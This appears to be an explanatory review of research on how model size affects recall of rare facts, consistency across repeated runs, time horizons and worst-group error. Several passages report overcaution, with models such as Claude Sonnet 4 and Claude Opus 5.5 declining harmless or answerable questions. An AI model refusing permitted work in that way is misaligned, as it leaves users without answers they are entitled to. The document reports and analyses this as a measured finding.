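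Citation counts better approximate the frequency of a single fact. Among the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size lowered this median by a little over half. The median understates a large model's ability to recall less-cited papers, because the model also lists famous ones. Even so, the drop in the median is far smaller than the factor of 1,600 for topics.

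Size and topic together explain 60% of the variance in quality across the 16 models, with size alone explaining 42%. Within single model families the figure rises to between 74% and 94%, although two of the four families contributed only three models each. Families differ a lot at equal size. At 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 scored 0.32 and Qwen3 scored 0.05. Even within one family, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.61 and its same-size successor, Llama 3.3, scored 0.45. Data and post-training therefore matter too, but the study can't separate their effects from those of size because it looked only at finished models.

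The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B cited an author called Smith on all 24 topics. Larger models more often cited a real paper but got some details wrong.

At the other end, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but both figures are far beyond the model sizes in the data.

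### Recall as a signal above noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula through superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept corresponds to a direction in an N-dimensional space. Up to N directions can all be at right angles, so that reading out one concept picks up nothing from the others. When there are more concepts than that, their directions overlap, and reading out one also picks up a little of many others, which acts as noise.

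Two concepts stored as random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 with a million. This overlap is noise, so a signal of 0.005 would be lost in the first case and clear in the second. The account assumes that a concept's signal grows as a power of how often the training data mentions it, and that N grows as a power of the parameter count. Recall then depends on the ratio of signal to noise. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so frequency and size contribute separate terms that add, as log₁₀ S and log₁₀ P do in the formula.

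Increasing a fact's frequency in the training data strengthens its signal, while enlarging the model lowers the noise for all facts. Larger models can therefore recall rarer facts even if those facts appear no more often in the data. The noise comes from interference when the model retrieves a fact. Huang and colleagues measured a different kind of interference, which occurs during training, but both kinds shrink as models grow.

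The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the trend. Smith and colleagues can observe only the combined slopes, so they can't check any of the assumed power laws separately. They chose the S-shaped curve because it conveniently keeps scores between 0 and 1, and they say the data fit their account without ruling out others. With a simple limit on storage, models would also learn rare facts last.

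### Questions in seven tiers of obscurity

References are an unusual kind of fact, with a fixed format and many copies online. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 short questions, mostly about places, institutions, works and computer scientists. He sorted them into seven tiers with the help of six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier. Li then tested other models and measured how much accuracy in each tier rose with a tenfold increase in size:

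| Tier | Example | First model to answer | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 points |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 7.6 billion | 14 points |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 32 billion | 28 points |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 235 billion | 30 points |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 1 trillion | 22 points |
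| 6 | Founding year of Museu da Misericórdia | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 8 points |
| 7 | Body of water that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into | None | 2 points |

Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve, and the curves for more obscure tiers start rising at larger model sizes. Averaged across tiers, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, average accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variance. The most obscure tier gained only 2 points, but its gains may not stay small, since the middle tiers also barely improved among small models before rising steeply. The strongest models correctly answer 22% to 28% of questions in the seventh tier, partly through lucky guesses.

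Li's selection of questions makes the fit look better. He dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a larger model in his set of six got them wrong and a smaller one got them right. Many of these were ambiguous, but the rule also removes any clear question on which size doesn't help. Li refitted the line with each model left out in turn, but this doesn't address the problem because all six models had already been used to choose the questions. SimpleQA, a separate test of factual questions that he didn't filter, provides better support. Size explained 90% of the variance in SimpleQA scores, though only ten models had published scores.

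Li's first version, from April 2026, had more serious problems, which Benjamin and Lawrence found by rerunning the code and reported in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but his code then raised negative tier scores to zero, which the paper said it did not do. This favored small models, which guess more often. Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about computer scientists, many of whom share a name with another researcher. Model size still explained about 78% to 92% of the variance, depending on the scoring choices.

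The figures above come from Li's revised version, which drops 89 questions and removes the penalty, so that a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, against 73% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older model. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge is therefore probably due to more frequent refusals, so scores for cautious models are lower bounds on the knowledge they have stored.

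Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them, but these estimates are too imprecise to be of much use. For GPT-5.5, the estimate was 9.7 trillion parameters in the first version, about 1.5 trillion with Benjamin and Lawrence's corrections, and 4.7 trillion in the revised version, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the open models he used to fit the line have about a trillion parameters or more.

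### Total and active parameters

Many large models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides part of the network into sections called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Across 41 such models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variance in accuracy, while active parameters, the ones used for each token, explained 41%. This makes sense if different experts store different facts, since a fact takes up parameters even when the model isn't using it.

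Benjamin and Lawrence point out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and that such a narrow range lowers the share of variance active parameters can explain. In their comparison, active parameters predicted a model's size only about 13% worse than total parameters did. Firmer evidence comes from controlled training by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time but stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than dense models of the same total size. Smith and colleagues' reference scores also followed total parameters across 28 models. Developers can therefore add room for rare facts without a matching increase in compute per token, although the model needs more memory to run.

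### Facts and skills at a fixed size

Small models have become much better at reasoning. The proposed densing law holds that the model size needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. Li tested whether this applies to recall of obscure facts, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. He fitted accuracy to both size and release date, so the date's coefficient measures the change in accuracy over time among models of equal size.

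The densing law would predict a gain of about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li measured 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. In the first version, Benjamin and Lawrence had tested this result by comparing models within the same company or family and by changing the scoring, and it held each time. The top of the interval is about 4 points a year, the same gain as making a model about 1.8 times as large. Slow improvement is possible, but not at a pace close to the densing law's.

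The same analysis gives very different trends for other tests. Among models of equal size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 2 points a month. Scores rose by 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.6 on MMLU, and by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, which is purely factual. The developers reported these scores, which cover 10 to 30 models per test. Part of the rise on GPQA Diamond may come from newer models reasoning at length before they answer, which takes more compute but no more parameters.

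Li's explanation is that skills, unlike arbitrary facts, can be compressed. One short procedure can add any of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. A better training method can help a model find that procedure and free the space taken up by memorized sums. But no procedure gives the founding years of 810,000 museums. Even if a model can narrow each one down to about 500 plausible years, it needs another 9 bits per museum to identify the right one. However good the training method, that takes 7.3 million bits in total, or 3.6 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

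This argument implies a limit on storage, but doesn't show that current models have reached it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the amount of useful knowledge stored by models of the same size varied twentyfold with the surrounding text, and Gu and colleagues raised recall of biographies by changing the data mixture. The flat trend suggests that developers either haven't given obscure facts a larger share of the training data or have done so only for facts that Li didn't ask about. They may consider programming a more valuable use of capacity than facts such as the founding years of provincial museums.

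Benjamin and Lawrence also object to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because its proponents never meant it to cover factual recall. A more careful conclusion is that open models released over these years became much better at reasoning for their size but barely better at recalling obscure facts.

### Which mentions count

A famous subject can have obscure facts. Thousands of pages may mention a well-known bridge, but few of them give its opening date. Li compared questions asking for an entity's name with questions asking for its founding year. For entities with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 73% of the name questions and 47% of the year questions. For entities with articles in five or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%.

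Popularity is an imperfect measure of how often a name appears in training data, which is a problem for every study that estimates frequency from it. Among the 345 computer scientists in Li's questions, citation counts and a related measure, the h-index, together explained only about 35% of the variance in how many models recognized them. Researchers credited with widely used software were recognized by many more models than their citations would suggest, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names. For a smaller set of entities, page views on English Wikipedia predicted recall better than the number of language editions did.

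Better counts would reduce this problem but not remove it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracks which facts models learn and forget during pretraining, and counts mentions of entities instead of matching strings of text. Even with these counts, frequency alone did not determine which facts the models learned. When a fact first appears in training and how the text names the entity may also matter.

### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

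*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that answers a question wrongly might still have the fact stored, whereas the studies of references and obscure questions treat a wrong answer as a missing fact. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the researchers gave models the original article text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. They counted the fact as stored if the model could then supply the answer without reasoning first. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, including two that reversed the direction, such as asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs.

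In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model did not store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Many of the newly stored facts were still hard to recall. The share of facts that a model in this family stored but failed to recall peaked at 40% without reasoning and 33% with it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts.

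Rarity had a larger effect on recall than on storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 85% of the popular facts it stored, but only 63% of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that for the strongest models, improving recall may now bring larger gains than further scaling.

Their definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counts as stored if a model succeeds on either of two tasks when given a long, helpful passage, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly without one. The passage may also help a model guess. Every fact comes from a Wikipedia article, so even the rare ones are fairly prominent compared with those in Li's hardest questions. Nobody has run the storage test on those questions, so it's unclear how many of the answers the largest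 models have stored.

Reasoning before answering helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for rare ones and 11 points for popular ones. None of the questions required several steps of deduction, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model reach facts it has already stored rather than derive the answer from other facts. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored.

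Li found a smaller effect. In 30 pairs of the same model with and without reasoning, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with reasoning on average. It was lower in some pairs, apparently because the model declined to answer more often when reasoning. The gains were largest in the third and fourth tiers and vanished in the seventh, which would make sense if reasoning helps a model retrieve only facts it has already stored.

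## Failures on easy questions and repeated runs

Tail reliability depends on how a model handles both obscure questions, such as the founding year of a provincial museum, and ordinary ones. Failures on ordinary questions are harder to anticipate because the model usually gets them right. Accuracy on a single attempt is a poor guide to these failures, since two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently when they repeat the same tasks.

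### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two assistants enter invoices into an accounting system, and each gets 95% of them right. Assistant A always fails on the same 5%, perhaps because it can't read one supplier's layout. Assistant B fails at random on one attempt in twenty. If each assistant processes every invoice eight times, the share of invoices it gets right all eight times, called pass^8, is 95% for A but only about 66% (0.95^8) for B.

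| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 95% | 95% |
| pass@8 | 95% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 95% | 66% |
| pass^100 | 95% | 0.6% |

If p is the chance of success on one task, pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks. For a given pass@1, this average is highest when every p is either 0 or 1, as with A, and lowest when every task has the same p, as with B. A model with a pass@1 of 95% therefore has a pass^8 between 66% and 95%, and finding where it falls in that range requires repeated runs.

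A's higher pass^8 doesn't necessarily make it the better assistant, because the two kinds of failure have different remedies. A company can find out which layout A can't read and send those invoices to a person, but running A again won't help. B's errors aren't tied to a layout, but repetition reduces them. If B processes each invoice three times and the company takes the majority result, the error rate falls from 5% to 0.7%. Without such a check, B's error rate on a single attempt would have to fall to 0.64% for its pass^8 to reach 95%.

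### Errors on easy questions up to GPT-4

The best-known study of errors on easy questions is *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They tested base and post-trained models from OpenAI's GPT family up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM family. These models are now old, so the study is interesting mainly for its method and the argument it started.

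Zhou and colleagues used five kinds of task and measured the difficulty of each in a way that people would recognize. The measure was the number of digits carried for addition, the number of letters for anagrams, how well known the city was for geography questions, and human difficulty ratings for science questions. Tasks that involved transforming a text counted as harder if they had more text and required more changes. The researchers phrased each question in 15 different ways and sorted the answers into correct, wrong and avoidant, where avoidant meant that the model declined to answer or gave an off-topic reply.

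Models did worse on questions that people find harder. But even the larger models with post-training made some errors on the easiest questions, and people could not be relied on to spot them. These models also avoided fewer questions than the early ones did, and much more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones to difficult questions. Rephrasing a question affected the larger models less, but it still changed some of their answers at every level of difficulty.

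Whether this amounts to being "less reliable" depends on the measure. Suppose an early model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and avoids 50. A later one answers 60 correctly and 35 incorrectly, and avoids 5. The title fits if we count wrong answers, which rise from 20 to 35, or if we take them as a share of all questions not answered correctly, which rises from 29% to 88%. It does not fit if we take wrong answers as a share of the questions each model tried to answer, which falls slightly, from 40% to 37%. The later model also answers twice as many questions correctly.

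The drop in avoidance is also weak evidence about the effect of size. A base model that drifts off topic isn't detecting that it lacks the answer, so losing that behavior matters little. Post-training can also restore avoidance, as it probably did for Claude Sonnet 4 on Li's obscure questions. The finding that models have no error-free range of easy questions has held up better, and it can be checked on current models.

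### Agents on five identical runs

Zhou and colleagues varied the phrasing of questions. Rabanser and colleagues also ran identical tasks repeatedly, with 15 models working as agents. They used the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, which require web browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. They ran each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, reformatted data and tools that failed 20% of the time.

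Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task that fails in all five. A four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

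In the invoice example, A would score 1. B would score 0.81 with unlimited runs, but its expected score with five runs per invoice is about 0.85, because a small sample often misses the rare failure. The error is larger for less predictable tasks. A task with a success rate of exactly 50% should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

Outcome consistency remained low for all 15 models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions across runs but in a different order. Over the 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench may be easier in this respect because it offers a limited set of actions, whereas on the open web an early misreading can send an agent down a completely different path.

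The overall score is an imprecise measure of progress on repeated runs, though. It averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates, and consistency is itself an average across outcomes, actions and costs. Whether an agent succeeds every time therefore counts for only a ninth of the total. Two of the three robustness measures, tolerance of tool faults and of reformatted data, had little room to improve because most models were already near the maximum.

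The test conditions may also have hidden some improvement. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero wherever they could. Models that reason before answering don't offer this setting, so they ran at their providers' defaults. Recent models are more likely to reason before answering, so they are more likely to have had a source of variation that the older ones lacked.

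Larger models were generally more robust but often less consistent, which Rabanser and colleagues think is because they know more ways to solve a problem. The consistency formula may also be part of the reason. A small model that fails a hard task five times out of five scores 1 on that task, while a larger model that solves it three times out of five scores 0.04, although most people would prefer the larger one. Rabanser and colleagues cite this kind of consistent failure to explain why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. Testing whether size makes failures on easy tasks rarer requires tasks that nearly every model can do.

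### Elementary questions and sixteen attempts

Google DeepMind published such a test in November 2026, in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 short questions that people without special knowledge can usually answer. One is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve reversing a sequence, following a formatting rule or keeping track of an object as it moves. More than half include an image. The 18 models tested had no search or other tools.

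The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row.

This standard is severe, because one wrong answer in 24 cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%. The family's score is the product of the pass^4 scores of its four questions, each asked six times. If a model answers a question correctly in five of the six runs, only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four runs contain no failure, so the question's pass^4 is one third.

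The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right at the first attempt, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. The table gives results for six of the 18 models, all at their highest tested reasoning effort:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
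| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues emphasize that every model can solve almost every family at least once, and conclude that the strongest models rarely fail for lack of ability. But that measure counts a family as solved if any one of sixteen answers is right, so a model that never solves one question can still pass by solving one of the other three. The scores for individual questions don't fit their conclusion for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are nearly identical, so, like assistant A, it solves almost all the questions every time and practically never solves about 11 of the 544. If it had instead failed at random on 2.2% of attempts, its family pass^4 would have been about 70%.

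Weaker models look more like assistant B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solves 84% of the questions at least once in four attempts but only 53% in all four. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions it failed in only some runs.

On these questions, stronger models are more consistent, unlike in Rabanser and colleagues' results. The two findings are compatible. When every model succeeds most of the time, a gain in accuracy moves the success probability p towards 1 and makes outcomes more uniform. On a hard task, a gain in accuracy can move p from 0 to one half, which makes outcomes less uniform.

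Larger tiers from the same company generally did better. Family pass^4 was 25.6% for the small GPT-6 Luna and 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. But Gemini 4 Neon, from Google's middle tier, scored 85.8% and beat the flagship Carbon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also beat the larger Opus 5.5, largely because Opus refused to answer some harmless questions. The companies don't disclose these models' sizes or how their training differed, so the results compare the tiers as sold and don't isolate the effect of parameter count.

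### What extra reasoning repairs

Comparing one model at two levels of reasoning effort is cleaner, since the parameters are the same. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 14 tokens of reasoning at low effort and 204 at the highest. Its pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%, while its pass@4 stayed at 97.9%. The extra reasoning removed nearly all of its occasional errors but almost none of its persistent ones. By contrast, Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at the highest, though it wrote nearly 800 tokens per answer even at low effort.

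Reasoning also helps much more with some kinds of question than others. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images. If a model misjudges where an arrow points, its further reasoning builds on that mistake.

Most of the remaining errors are of this visual kind. A language model that labeled the errors attributed 73% of wrong answers to misperceiving an image, most often the position, direction or number of objects. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Among the nine best models, family pass^4 ranged from 83% to 97% on text questions and from 64% to 89% on questions with images.

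Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, and 111 of them came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. In another 8% of all wrong answers, the model treated the question as a more familiar one, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. The unaltered riddle is presumably far more common in the training data, so this resembles the competition between common and rare cases during training.

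On the original questions, people were most accurate on images and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks, while the models showed the reverse order. Zhou and colleagues found that models are mostly less accurate on questions that people find harder. They measured this within a task, by comparing short anagrams with long ones, whereas Kelly and colleagues compared different kinds of task. So a user who sees a model solve a difficult logic puzzle can't infer that it will count the keys on a ring correctly.

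### Questions chosen because models failed them

An error rate of 2% to 4% on elementary questions is less alarming than it sounds, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had already got wrong. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A variant qualified only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. Questions that all the panel models answered reliably, which probably include most of what people ask assistants every day, were excluded.

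If all five models had the same independent chance of failing a question, the filter's twenty attempts would catch a question with a 5% failure rate about 64% of the time, but one with a 0.1% failure rate only 2% of the time. The test therefore contains far more troublesome questions than an ordinary sample would, so its error rates don't apply to everyday use.

The test is still useful for comparing models. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the filter didn't select for those models' mistakes. Some questions must also have been included because of one-off mistakes by older models, which would make the test easier for newer ones. The remaining failures reflect weaknesses that have persisted beyond at least one generation of models.

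Models from different companies share many of these weaknesses. In one group of four related questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. Asking a second company's model to check the first would give little protection against such an error.

The scores show that models fail in places where people wouldn't expect it, but they don't show that models are less dependable than people on these questions overall, because nobody gave people the sixteen-answer test. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, working without a calculator or other tools. Even on the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, and the twelve best models had a higher pass@1 than that on the full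 test. A person who made random errors on 9% of questions would get sixteen in a row right only about one time in five.

### Longer tasks at higher success rates

Requiring greater reliability also shortens the tasks that a model can handle. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. A model's 50% horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks that it completes 80% of the time. In METR's original study from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

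METR calculates both from a curve fitted to successes and failures on tasks of many lengths:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and s measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, s is 1. The 99% horizon would then be 1/99 as long as the 50% horizon, or about 36 seconds for a model with a 50% horizon of an hour.

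METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that both horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If so, reliability follows capability after a delay. METR reported in November 2026 that the 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. With an s of 1, the 80% horizon would be about 7 hours and would reach 27 hours after two more doublings, or about seven months. The 99% horizon would take almost seven doublings, or two years, to reach 27 hours.

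The last of these figures comes from a part of the curve that nobody has measured. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The range of tasks also limits the measurement of long horizons. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the 27-hour figure comes from a newer, harder set. The success rates also cover only work that a program can score automatically. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged the quality of their work as a whole.

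Task length also doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard. With a 27-hour horizon and an s of 1, a model should fail a one-minute task about once in 1,600 attempts. The picture questions in *Humanity's First Exam* typically took people about a minute, and every model failed them far more often than that. These questions don't refute the curve, because most are unlike METR's software tasks and Kelly and colleagues picked them for being troublesome. But anyone using a time horizon to decide what is safe to delegate should first check that the work resembles METR's tasks.

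A horizon also can't distinguish assistant A from assistant B. A model could score 80% on tasks of a given length by solving the same four fifths of them on every run, or by solving each one in four runs out of five.

### Whether capability brings reliability by itself

A model with a low enough error rate will also be reliable across repeated runs. If a model fails a fraction e of its attempts, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is at most k × e, however the failures are distributed. A model with an error rate of 0.1% therefore has a pass^8 of at least 99.2%. This gives some support to the view that reliability needs no separate attention because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring perfect consistency, but consider the point irrelevant in practice because current agents are far from perfect on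 realistic tasks and researchers keep devising harder ones.

The best evidence for the first view comes from tasks that stay the same. On Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions, family pass^4 rises from under 20% in the weakest model to over 90% in the strongest. It can rise quickly between successive versions, as it did from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2. METR's horizons also support this view, since success on a task of fixed length rises from 50% to 80% as models improve.

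Rabanser and colleagues' flat trend is the main evidence on the other side, but it is weakened by how little of their overall score depends on repeated success. Their strongest point is about how people use these systems. The variation between runs, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, is greatest when a model succeeds half the time. A company that gives its agent the same booking task every year will see failures become rare, while one that hands over harder work with each new model will keep its agents in the range where outcomes are least predictable, however capable they become. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the tasks get harder as models improve.

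Some failures on easy tasks also seem to need targeted fixes. Extra reasoning barely reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's persistent failures, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that fixing them will require better visual perception and less sensitivity to small changes in a question. Refusals depend on post-training. They lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family pass^4 by more than four points, although the model may well have been able to answer correctly.

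None of these studies can show how much of the improvement comes from model size. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that scaling alone is not enough, but they say that settling the question would take experiments that control for model size, training data and the software around the agent. These experiments would have to run each model many times on every task to catch rare failures. With six runs per question, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, there is a 94% chance of missing a failure that happens once in a hundred attempts.

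## Worst-group error and shifted data

Running the same task many times can show that a model is inconsistent, but it won't reveal a failure that affects only a few kinds of user unless the test includes enough of those users. For example, an assistant might serve English speakers well on every run but regularly misunderstand Welsh speakers.

### Measuring the worst cases

Worst-group error depends on how the evaluator divides the cases into groups. A related measure from finance, conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 10%. In an invented example, a phone company replaces its support assistant with a larger model:

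| Group | Share of questions | Error, smaller model | Error, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 4% | 2% |
| Spanish | 20% | 8% | 5% |
| Polish | 8% | 15% | 12% |
| Welsh | 2% | 30% | 35% |
| Average | | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Worst 10% of questions | | 18% | 16.6% |
| Worst group | | 30% | 35% |

The worst 10% of questions are the Polish and Welsh ones, so the larger model's average error on them is (8 × 12% + 2 × 35%) / 10, or 16.6%. The larger model is better by this measure but worse by worst-group error. Averaging over the worst 2% would give the worst-group error, and averaging over 100% would give the ordinary average.

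An evaluator can also apply conditional value at risk to individual questions rather than groups, but this requires a graded score such as loss. With right-or-wrong scores, the worst 4% of the larger model's answers would all be wrong.

Worst-group error is sensitive to chance when groups are small. If a model's true error rate is 10% in each of 20 groups and a test has 20 questions per group, the worst group will show an error rate of 25% or more over half the time. The measure also misses any group that nobody labeled. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) argues that communities can disagree about what a good answer is, so a single metric may not suit all of them.

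### Misleading cues and memorized exceptions

A model can do badly on a group because a shortcut that works for most of the training data fails for that group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this with image classifiers in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can usually classify the bird by its background. The other, CelebA, consists of celebrity photographs, which the model classifies by hair color. Few of the blond people in it are men, so gender is a misleading cue.

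Sagawa and colleagues trained models of increasing size and gave rare groups extra weight, so that each group counted equally towards the training loss. Larger models had a lower average error on new images but a higher worst-group error:

| Dataset | Lowest worst-group error, smaller models | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
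| Simulated data | 28.5% | about 55% |

The large models classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues argue that models with enough capacity to do this tend towards the solution that requires the least memorization. Their simulation had 3,000 training examples, and the cue matched the label in 90% of them, so a model that relies on the cue needs to memorize only the 300 exceptions. If a model relying on the real features would misjudge 20% of the examples because those features are noisy, it would have to memorize 600. Relying on the cue then requires less memorization, but memorizing those 300 exceptions doesn't help the model classify new ones.

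A small model can't memorize the exceptions. Because they carry extra weight, relying on the cue would produce a high loss, so the model learns the real features instead. The extra weight has little effect on a large model, because once the model fits every example, there is almost no loss left to multiply.

The simulation supports this account. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size or replaced the cue with noise, larger models had a lower worst-group error. Discarding most of the common examples had the same effect on real images. A large model trained on only 3.4% of the CelebA training data, balanced across groups, had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was about the same as that of the best small model trained on the full training set.

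### Why larger pretrained models did better

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found no such harm from size. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network, training each to minimize average loss without group labels or reweighting. Some networks started from random parameters, and others had been pretrained on a large general dataset.

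Among pretrained models, larger ones had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds. The error was about 18% lower for a network with 152 layers than for one with 18. Larger pretrained versions of BERT, an early language model, also did better on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The misleading cue there is negation, because sentences with words like "never" are usually contradictions. The worst group, negated sentences that follow from the other sentence, makes up 1,483 of 205,357 training examples. Size made little difference on CelebA or for any network trained from scratch.

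Part of the disagreement comes from how well the small models did on rare groups to begin with. Sagawa and colleagues' small models did well only because training gave those groups extra weight. Without that weighting, Sagawa and colleagues also found high worst-group error at every size, so larger models could not do much worse than small ones. Pham and colleagues' models, trained in the ordinary way, classified only 39% of the worst Waterbirds group correctly, compared with 85% for an earlier method that used group labels to minimize the worst group's loss.

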